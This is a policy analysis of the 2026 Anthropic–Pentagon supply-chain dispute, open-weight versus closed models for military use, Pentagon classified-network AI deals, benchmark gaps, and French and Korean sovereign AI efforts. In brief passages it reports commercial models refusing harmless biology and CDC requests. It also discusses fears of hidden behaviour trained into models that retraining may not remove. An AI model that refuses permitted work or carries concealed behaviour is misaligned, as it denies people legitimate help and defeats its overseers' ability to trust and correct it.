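Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The California case concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's instruction to contractors, and a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

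On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the 2010 law by making the designation. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. Government lawyers had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

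The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lawfare describes the government's fear that the company had built undisclosed guardrails into Claude to enforce its own moral views, and that these might endanger troops or civilians. Judge Lin thought the officials' conduct was inconsistent with that fear. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". Lin did not dispute the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another company.

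The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the measure, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the court also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

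Some of the disagreement probably comes from a difference between the laws. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", so a court can apply the 2018 law without deciding that an American company is hostile. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects to this in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the majority has given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and expects more uncertainty for contractors.

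On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they make a rehearing a serious possibility. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Judge Lin's ruling had struck down the ban covering the rest of the government.

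### Whether the ruling favours open weights

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Open weights would remove only part of that risk. Nobody can remotely change a copy that an army runs itself, but a supplier can also influence a model in ways that open weights don't prevent.

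| Kind of influence | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's hosted service | Open weights, permissive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained in before delivery | Possible, though the Pentagon tests each model | Possible | Possible, though the user can test and retrain |
| Changes or shutdown after delivery | Impossible, on the evidence in court | Possible, at least through the filters | Impossible |
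| New versions | Come from Anthropic, and the Pentagon tests them first | Come from OpenAI, which also updates its filters | Come from any maker, and the user decides whether to install them |
| Limits on use | Two prohibited uses | Three prohibited uses, within "all lawful use" | None |

Open weights help only modestly against hidden guardrails, because the maker of an open model trains it before publishing it, just as Anthropic trained Claude. An army with the weights can inspect and retrain the model, but it can't be sure of finding every unwanted behaviour. If influence over training is enough to make a supplier a risk, then every AI company is a risk, including those that publish their weights. American officials would probably apply that reasoning to Chinese open models first.

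According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, Claude on classified networks did not carry the risk of changes after delivery that comes with a hosted service. In this respect, the installed closed model protected the Pentagon as well as an open one would have. The ruling therefore supports having a copy rather than renting access, but it gives little reason to prefer an open copy to a closed one.

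Open weights have a clearer advantage in the last row. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a company whose AI the military relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses". A model under Apache 2.0 removes this problem because its maker reserves no such control, but a licence that bars military use, like that of Muse Spark Open, would make it worse.

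### The argument for sovereign control

Three writers used the dispute to argue for open weights in general. Robert Dees and James Marks, both retired US Army major generals, wrote commentaries for Fortune, and Grogan published a long preprint within days of the ban. They argue that a government should decide how its military uses AI, that a closed lab can interfere with those decisions, and that holding the weights prevents that interference. They conclude that the United States should build or support strong open models.

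Fortune's short biographies of the generals list their military careers and Marks's work as a CNN analyst. They mention no financial interest in open models, but biographies this short could easily omit a board seat or a consulting client. Grogan, who writes from an organisation called Universitas AI, also tells investors that value is moving from the AI labs to firms with proprietary data and security clearances. The paper is therefore partly an investment thesis, and it leans towards the conclusion that the labs are replaceable.

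In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) argues that a few unaccountable companies have "effective veto power" over how the United States uses AI. He wants elected officials and military leaders to settle the limits on autonomy, targeting and surveillance. Few people would dispute that they should have the final say, but Anthropic could only decide what it sold, not what the military did. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a government that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it. Refusing to sell amounts to a veto only when there is nobody else to buy from, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

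Grogan argues more carefully that the danger lies in the supplier's discretion rather than in any particular restriction. A power company can't cut off an arms factory because it disapproves of the weapons, and on this view an AI company embedded in military operations should not be able to either. The comparison works well for sudden withdrawal but less well for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which was closer to an aircraft manufacturer's warning about maximum load. An air force may decide to exceed that load, but it would be foolish to forbid the manufacturer from stating a limit.

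A supplier's limits can also protect the public from its own government by covering any gaps in surveillance law until Congress closes them. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although they may have cared more about a contractor being punished than about its terms. The protection was weak in this case because Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept its promise, and the restriction lasted only until the Pentagon found suppliers that set fewer limits. The Pentagon would not have had to make that promise to use open weights under a permissive licence.

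The second premise is that a closed lab can interfere with military work. Marks complains that Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, refused harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria. Fable 5 had filters that Claude Gov did not, so its refusals are poor evidence about military systems. A better example is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and there is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But the agency had to ask its supplier for a change that it could have attempted itself with an open model.

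Marks also observes that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network, and praises the Pentagon for buying from several AI companies. This is sound advice, but it weakens the case for open weights. A military with contracts at four closed labs can withstand a dispute with one of them. Open weights would be most useful against terms that all four insist on. In 2026 the labs did not all insist on the same terms, and the Pentagon got its standard accepted.

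Dees also says China can adapt open models such as DeepSeek's without the corporate rules that constrain American firms. The Chinese military may well have an easier time with its suppliers, but more because of the Communist Party's power over Chinese companies than because the weights are public.

Dees's argument also requires only that the government possess a model's weights, not that they be published. He wants models that the United States and its closest allies "can control, audit, and deploy without external constraint". A published model meets that description, but China can download it too. The Pentagon could get the same control by commissioning a model and keeping the weights secret, or by buying a lab's weights outright with no limits on their use. Both options would cost the government more than using published weights.

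Grogan believes open models had already solved the problem, because any agency could run OpenAI's gpt-oss on a classified network without the company's involvement. But six months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the Pentagon signed a contract for the company's closed models, so officials evidently thought those models were worth the dependence. Grogan also argues that AI labs cannot meet the security standards for classified work because they employ so many people from abroad, but Anthropic had held a Top Secret facility clearance.

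The government's dealings with Anthropic after the ban are the hardest evidence for all three writers to explain. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and offered it to selected users for defensive work. Senior White House officials met Amodei ten days later to discuss working together on it. According to press reports in the court record, the NSA, although part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time. A stored copy of an older open model would not have helped, because the officials wanted a capability that only Anthropic had. They also wanted help from its staff, and the company was in frequent contact with several agencies about how best to use the model.

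## The May 2026 classified-network agreements

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon looked for more suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight American companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Two of the eight were to supply open models, but by early December there was no public evidence that either company's models had been used for classified work. The models officials talk about using are ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which are all closed. The best American open model is about six months behind the leading closed models.

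### What the eight companies supply

The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 networks handle secret data and that Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

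A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies with agreements already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. Oracle joined a few hours after the Pentagon announced the first seven companies. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on television that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". So he had signed open-source suppliers, which he called "a new effort here at the department", along with infrastructure companies and makers of proprietary models. The Pentagon did not list the products each company would provide, so the table sorts the companies into Michael's three categories by what they sell.

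| Company | Main contribution | Other relevant business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models (ChatGPT) | Published the open gpt-oss models in 2025 |
| Google | Closed models (Gemini) | Cloud hosting, and the small open Gemma models |
| SpaceX | Closed models (Grok) | Rents out computing power |
| Nvidia | Open models (Nemotron) | Sells AI chips |
| Reflection | Open models (Beam, from October) | |
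| Microsoft | Cloud hosting | |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud hosting | Amazon published an open model, Ergo, in December |
| Oracle | Cloud hosting | |

The cloud companies could matter a good deal to open models. The Pentagon could move Nemotron, like Llama, from one cloud to another, but it can use Gemini only where Google agrees to run it.

In the announcement, the Pentagon promised to keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" but did not describe that architecture. Signing eight companies ensures that another supplier is available when one leaves, though it does less to make switching easy.

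Michael gave some evidence in September that the military can switch models. He told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the part inside Palantir's systems had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. He said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had just had a long public dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to call the move a success. Still, if his account is right, the Pentagon's largest AI targeting system switched from one closed model to two others in well under six months.

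Michael also said relying on one model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He wanted several because the lead changes every month or even every week. An open model can protect the Pentagon against a supplier's refusal even if it is somewhat worse than the leading models. But if officials mainly want the best current model, they will seldom choose an open one.

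### GenAI.mil

Most military users use AI through GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By May, the War Department counted over 1.3 million users, who had sent tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of between 15 and 75 prompts per person over five months, so many had probably tried it only a few times.

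Google's Gemini was the first commercial model on the platform and the only one for eight months. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are closed models cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

Three closed models give the Pentagon reasonable protection against lock-in for ordinary chat, since a user who loses one can type the same question into another. Agents are harder to move, and users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of them by May, when Gemini was the only commercial model on offer. The platform's version of ChatGPT lets users build custom GPTs, which are saved chatbots with their own instructions and files. Somebody would have to rebuild these for a different model, and if each office has written its own, a central team may not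 know how many there are.

The way the Pentagon delivers a model may also matter more than which model it is. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no API to let other software call its models, and that it could not work inside an email inbox or run agents. Since the Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, the official presumably meant agents that can act in other programs. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it is much larger than most people would expect from a model a few months older. An open model connected to an office's email and databases might well help more than a better closed model in a chat window.

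The Pentagon is also slow to add closed models. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow Gemini, but the Pentagon did not add them until the end of August 2026. A six-month lag in open-weight models' capability looks less serious to a buyer that needs eight months to install a closed model, although the version it installs may be recent.

### Nemotron

Nvidia is the more established of the two open suppliers. On 31 May it announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) rated it the most capable American open model at the time. It scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index, and the next best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 39. Nvidia has kept publishing models since, and at its Washington conference in December it presented Nemotron 4 Super and several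 smaller models, according to Delgado's *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (2026).

Nvidia probably has a steadier motive than Meta to keep publishing open models, because it sells chips, which an agency must buy to run one on its own premises. Buyers can therefore expect new versions of Nemotron as long as the releases help sell hardware.

Palantir began offering Nemotron to US agencies on air-gapped systems at the end of June. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. As described, the offer is close to what advocates of open weights ask for, except that agencies would still rely on Palantir. But this was a product announcement, and Mitchell does not identify an agency that had bought the product.

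Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published on 1 December, is the closest thing to evidence of use. Scale AI fine-tuned a small open model to write intelligence reports for a Defense Department customer. It claims that the model does this better than leading closed models at less than 1% of the cost, and that it runs on portable devices where officers have no communications. The company gives no scores for the comparison and doesn't say whether the customer uses the model on a classified network. Most of the post concerns Nemotron, but Scale AI doesn't name the model it fine-tuned.

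Scale AI is more specific about some safety training it gave Nemotron. Each test paired a request the model should decline with a similar one it should complete. Before the training, one version, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined only 8% of requests to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age. Afterwards it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful hiring tasks. It still failed to decline about two fifths of the unlawful requests, but the improvement is some evidence that developers can teach a model the kind of distinction that military models need.

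Scale AI argues that such training matters most on air-gapped networks, where no outside filter can catch what the model lets through. Its example is an analyst who asks for a summary of a chemical plant accident and then, on the pretext of a training exercise, asks how to cause one.

None of this shows Nemotron in use on a classified network. The lack of reports isn't conclusive, because the military keeps much of its work there secret. But Michael readily told reporters which closed models Maven's users preferred, and an official who had called open source a new effort would have had good reason to mention a success. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against Nemotron's use than against Beam's, because Nemotron had been available throughout the move away from Claude, while Beam was seven weeks old at the start of December.

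Hardware may be part of the explanation. In July, Nvidia gave the Naval Postgraduate School a DGX GB300, a computer built to train and run large models. It was the first system of its kind in the US military, according to *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026). Older machines and secure commercial clouds can also run open models, but a military whose first system of this type was a gift to a school was not well prepared to run many large models itself.

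### Reflection signs first and publishes later

Reflection joined the Pentagon's list five and a half months before it published a model, so the Pentagon signed the company based on its founders, investors and plans. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024. It first built coding agents and then presented itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. The agreement cost the Pentagon little if it paid nothing in advance, and it gave Reflection a credential to show other customers.

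Within weeks, Reflection also agreed to supply models to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and quantum computing. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that the laboratories will be able to adapt the models to their own data, and that Reflection will use the department's computers for its work on Genesis projects. Laskin argued that scientists cannot make discoveries with a closed model, just as engineers could not do rocket science without taking the rocket apart.

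That is true of research into how the model itself works, and a laboratory with secret data has good reasons to want its own copy. For most other science, a researcher needs a capable model. When Amazon introduced its own open model in December, it published scores on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests whether an agent can carry out research tasks on a computer (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 68% of the tasks and Reflection's Beam completed 1%. Amazon competes with Reflection and ran the test itself, but Beam's result is consistent with Artificial Analysis (2026), which found that most open models scored below 10%.

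Reflection also depends on four other companies on the Pentagon's list. It rents chips in a SpaceX data centre for $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. SpaceX owns Grok, so one of the Pentagon's closed suppliers can force one of its two open suppliers to find new computers in three months. Reflection ran much of Beam's training environment on Google's and Amazon's clouds. Nvidia makes the chips and has invested $800 million in Reflection.

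SpaceX could therefore delay Reflection's next model, though it could not withdraw Beam. A larger risk for the Pentagon is that Nvidia and Reflection, its two suppliers of open-weight models, become one company. The forecasting firm FutureSearch cites an October Financial Times report that Nvidia was in talks to raise its stake in Reflection or buy it outright.

Reflection's finances make such a sale plausible. The SpaceX rent comes to $6.3 billion over the full term, and Reflection had raised about $4.6 billion. FutureSearch expects Reflection's revenue to reach about $60 million a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, earning one month's rent would take two and a half years. The forecast is very uncertain, ranging from $5 million to $380 million, because a single government contract could change it suddenly. FutureSearch describes Reflection's federal and foreign deals, including the one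 with the Pentagon, as "All memoranda, none priced".

### Beam

Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a military use the model for anything. Meta's larger Muse Spark Open, released a day earlier, bars military use. Reflection also published its recipes for post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The recipes go beyond what most makers of open models release and should make it easier for an army's engineers to retrain Beam.

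Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion for each token. Reflection designed it to finish tasks in few tokens. In the last stage of training, Reflection rewarded the model for good results on tasks and reduced the reward for unnecessary tokens. If a developer applies such a penalty carelessly, the model learns to give up, because that takes the fewest tokens. Antonoglou said the remedy was a great deal of practice (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's best chips.

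*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports Reflection's claim that Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models. Greater efficiency lowers the bills of companies that pay by the token. A military that runs the model on its own machines instead gets faster responses or can serve more people with the same chips. That would be useful on a ship or at a remote base, provided that the model can do the task.

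Reflection claimed only that Beam matched the capability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July that its maker had replaced in August. FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tenth among open models and sixteen points behind the best of them.

### How far behind open models are

Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, far behind the 58 of Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model when Beam was released. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but that score isn't comparable because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests on 27 October. Opus 5.5's score is from the earlier version, and Beam's appears to be too.

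The change shows how much an index depends on the tests it includes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on 23 October, three points below Opus 5.5. Within four days, Artificial Analysis had added harder tests of coding and scientific research and based 60% of the index on private questions or answers. Neither model had changed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46 while Opus 5.5 still scored 58, which widened the gap to 12 points.

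*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) avoids this problem by using a second index from the same company, which puts older and newer models on one scale. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo, then the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

The lag also grows while a model sits on a server. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. A military that tests a model for six months before approving it should add those six months to the lag, whether the model is open or closed. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. This matters when a lab gives the government early access, as Anthropic did with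 Mythos.

Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, because its questions are available. No AI company has seen a military's own tasks, so they are more like a private test, and the longer estimate is probably safer for a defence ministry to plan with.

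Amazon's figures support the same conclusion. The table gives scores out of 100 on four tests. The first comes from an independent leaderboard, and Amazon ran the other three.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (knowledge work) | 69.5 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 48.5 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 71.3 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 42.0 |
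| FMR-Bench (Amazon's private software tasks) | 85.3 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 26.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research) | 61.2 | 67.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 |

On the first two tests, the best open models are level with the closed ones or slightly ahead. On Amazon's private tasks they are 15 to 27 points behind, and on scientific research the gap is wider. Amazon chose the private tasks and may have built Ergo for similar work, which could explain why Ergo beats Kimi on them. But Amazon had no reason to favor Anthropic or OpenAI, so the closed models' lead on these tasks is more convincing than Ergo's lead over the other open models.

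### What an index can tell a military buyer

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It therefore gives a fair idea of how well a model would write software for a logistics office or work through a long document. A low score is also a useful warning, because a model that cannot complete ordinary office tasks is unlikely to manage complicated planning that uses the same skills.

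Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists no military tests. Its tests don't measure whether a model knows an army's doctrine, notices a planted false report or refuses a lawful question about explosives. Judging by EdgeRunner AI's benchmark, refusals alone could reverse the ranking for some jobs. The index gives only 5% of its weight to avoiding invented answers, although inventing facts is a serious fault in an intelligence report.

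The leading scores also depend on plenty of computing power. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting to get 58, at a cost of about $10 a task. At the lowest setting, the model scored 35 and cost about a tenth as much. The best downloadable open model at the time scored 32 at its highest setting. On a classified network with few chips and many users, the closed model may have to run at low effort, where it loses much of its advantage. The open model would face the same shortage, so a buyer should compare the two on the hardware it has.

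The index also tests models as released, so it doesn't measure any gains from fine-tuning them for a particular task. Scale AI's claim about intelligence writing is therefore plausible, even without published scores.

According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models keep making new kinds of task possible, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. This pattern probably applies to armies too. Open models have long been able to translate text and summarise documents, but in April officials still wanted Anthropic's Mythos for finding unknown security flaws. A military could reasonably use open models for tasks like translation and rent closed ones for tasks like finding flaws, as long as it reviews every few months which tasks still need a closed model.

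### The Chinese lead and the arrival of Ergo

A buyer willing to use any open model could choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the leading closed models. The Pentagon signed agreements only with American companies and promised its forces tools from "the resilient American technology stack". If it keeps to American models, its best open choice is Ergo, which is about six months behind. Before Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, its main open options were Beam and Nemotron.

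Refusing Chinese models therefore makes the Pentagon more dependent on American closed labs. An official who wants to replace a closed model with an open one has to accept a larger loss of quality, and is more likely to switch to another closed lab, as happened with Claude. The refusal may still be right, since retraining does not reliably remove hidden behaviour from a model, but the Pentagon gives up more quality whenever Chinese open models improve faster than American ones.

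The Chinese military has a wider choice of open models, because it can download Ergo and Beam as well as Kimi. A policy of relying on open weights alone would therefore suit the Chinese military better than the American one. But China's lead in open models doesn't give it better AI overall, because the best models are still closed. The United States leads in closed models, and the Pentagon can buy most of them.

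Ergo makes the American position considerably stronger. It has 1.1 trillion weights and comes from Amazon, which already hosts classified work and had signed one of the May agreements. Amazon has not said that the agreement covers Ergo, which was not yet public at the time. The company optimised the model for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easily others can run it at first. Common open-source software for running models supports Ergo, so any difficulty may not last. In the meantime, an agency that wants the best American open model may find it simplest to rent it from Amazon's cloud, but it would then rely on one company for the model, the chips and the hosting.

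An agency that wants to avoid Chinese models also has to know which models its contractors build on. Many American companies already use Chinese open models because they are cheap, and fine-tuning can hide where a model came from. Scale AI described its intelligence-writing model only as a small open-source one. The customer presumably knows more than the public, but a contract that bans Chinese models would need to require the contractor to name the base model and let the government check the files.

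## France and South Korea seek models they control

OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to US government orders, and in June 2026 one such order cut allied users off from Anthropic's newest models. By then, France's armed forces ministry had an agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of some of its models, and South Korea was paying domestic companies to build models. A South Korean retailer also plans a "sovereign AI cloud" based on open models from the American company Reflection. The French and Korean programmes give their governments more control over where models run and who can alter them. Both programmes still depend on American chips, and an irreplaceable domestic supplier would have much the same leverage as a foreign one.

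### What the French ministry agreed with Mistral

The ministry works with Mistral through AMIAD, the AI agency it created in May 2024 to turn experiments into systems that forces can use. In March 2025 the two signed a first protocol. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), they would do joint research on subjects such as robotics and models small enough to run inside equipment, and turn some of Mistral's products into tools for French defence.

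A larger agreement followed on 16 December 2025, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026. It lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services may use Mistral's models, software and services. Public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, may use them too. AMIAD oversees the agreement.

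Mistral's models will run on "France's own infrastructure", according to a company statement quoted by Reuters. The ministry can run them on Asgard, its supercomputer for classified work, which it describes as the most powerful of its kind in Europe. France can therefore use the models on secret data without sending it to a company's servers. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon does not allow this.

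France's rights over the weights are less clear. Mistral publishes some models, including Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the ministry could modify and keep those without any agreement. Other Mistral models require a licence agreement. In late 2025 the French state's digital office agreed to test Mistral Medium in government products until June 2026, and the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) calls the models in that trial proprietary. A French government office that buys from Mistral can therefore still be a closed lab's customer.

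The public accounts of the defence agreement do not say which models it covers, what it costs, whether Mistral restricts their use, or who will own the adapted models. Mistral says it will fine-tune models on defence data to meet operational needs, so some of the resulting weights will reflect what the company's engineers learned from the ministry's records. If the ministry only licenses those weights, its position resembles the Pentagon's with Claude on classified networks, and its right to use them might end with the contract in late 2028. Mistral promises "technological independence" in *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), which does not mention any of these terms.

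### Adapting Mistral 7B to French defence

AMIAD also supplied the documents for EvalLLM2025, a competition that tested how well outside teams could adapt language models to defence. The telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France based their joint entry on a version of Mistral 7B, an open French model (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*).

AMIAD provided almost 9,000 documents. About two thirds came from the ministry's website and Wikipedia. The rest were internal, mostly notices from the armed forces' official bulletin, plus 237 files of doctrine and lessons from past operations. Ouest-France added 10,910 articles published since 2022, to cover events that the model had probably not seen.

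The team trained the model in two stages, first on the raw documents and then on exercises based on them, much as the SALUTE researchers later did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini generated about 90,000 of these exercises from the ministry's texts, each requiring a summary, a title, a fact or a choice between several answers. The team built six versions of the model, leaving out different parts of the training to see what each part contributed. The table compares two of these versions with the original model and two larger general models.

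| Model | Multiple choice, % | Factual questions, % | Acronyms, % | Summaries, out of 5 | General knowledge in French, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 57.5 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.24 | 48.6 |
| Trained on questions only | 65.4 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 3.93 | 49.5 |
| Trained on documents, then questions | 65.6 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 3.66 | 42.6 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 68.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 3.55 | 66.8 |
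| GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 3.83 | 76.8 |

Training on questions alone raised the multiple-choice score by eight points. To explain military acronyms, the model also needed training on the documents, and even then it explained only 19 of 128. The first stage also made the model worse at following instructions, and some versions gave rambling or repetitive answers. The version in the third row recovered because the team added several thousand general exercises in French. It still lost six points on general knowledge, so the paper's claim that general performance stayed comparable or improved fits the question-only version better.

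The factual scores are the most discouraging. Rousseau and colleagues seem to have used all of the ministry's documents in the first stage of training, including the passages behind the test questions. The models would therefore have been trained on the answers three times, yet the best one answered only 13% of the questions correctly. The automatic marking looked for a particular name, date or number, so it may have missed some good answers. Even so, the result is another reason to pair a fine-tuned model with document search.

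The best adapted version also outscored the original model on AMIAD's own sample questions about defence, though there were very few of them. It answered 19 of the 30 multiple-choice questions correctly, while the original answered 13.

Both training stages for the fullest version of the adaptation used about 30 kilowatt-hours, a few euros' worth of electricity. A ministry with its own computers and a few capable engineers could do the same without Mistral's help.

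However, the project used American chips and AI models. The team trained on Nvidia H200s, used OpenAI's models to write the exercises and mark the summaries, and used Anthropic's Claude to help vary the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini ran on a server in Norway. This was acceptable for documents that AMIAD was willing to give to competitors, but not for classified ones. The ministry could run an open model on its own machines to do the same jobs, though the exercises might be somewhat worse.

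### South Korea's state-backed models

South Korea's science ministry launched a competition in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The model was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government selected five teams and gave them computing power. After two elimination rounds, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained, and the government promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to support them in the second half of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

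South Korea's national AI model project eliminated Motif Technologies, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The judges based 60 of the 100 points on expert and user assessments, and officials thought Motif's model less usable. Those criteria may have been sensible for choosing a model for Korean industry, but a military that builds on the state's choice could end up with a weaker model than the country's best.

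In May 2026 South Korea's defence ministry agreed with SK Telecom to develop a defence model from the company's entry in the competition, using chips that the government allots to national AI projects. Digital Today reports that they would begin with a lightweight version. SK Telecom's first large model in the competition had 519 billion weights, so a smaller one would be much easier to run on military computers. The first aims are modest. In a press release carried by IoT Global Network, the company said it expects the partnership to make defence administration more efficient.

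In a second project, the ministry has invited bids to put a defence language model into command and control, the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌* (강, 2026) describes two rival groups, each with an arms maker as prime contractor. LIG's group includes Samsung SDS, and Hanwha's includes Naver Cloud. Naver is bidding even though it lost state backing for a general model when it became one of the first two teams to leave the national competition.

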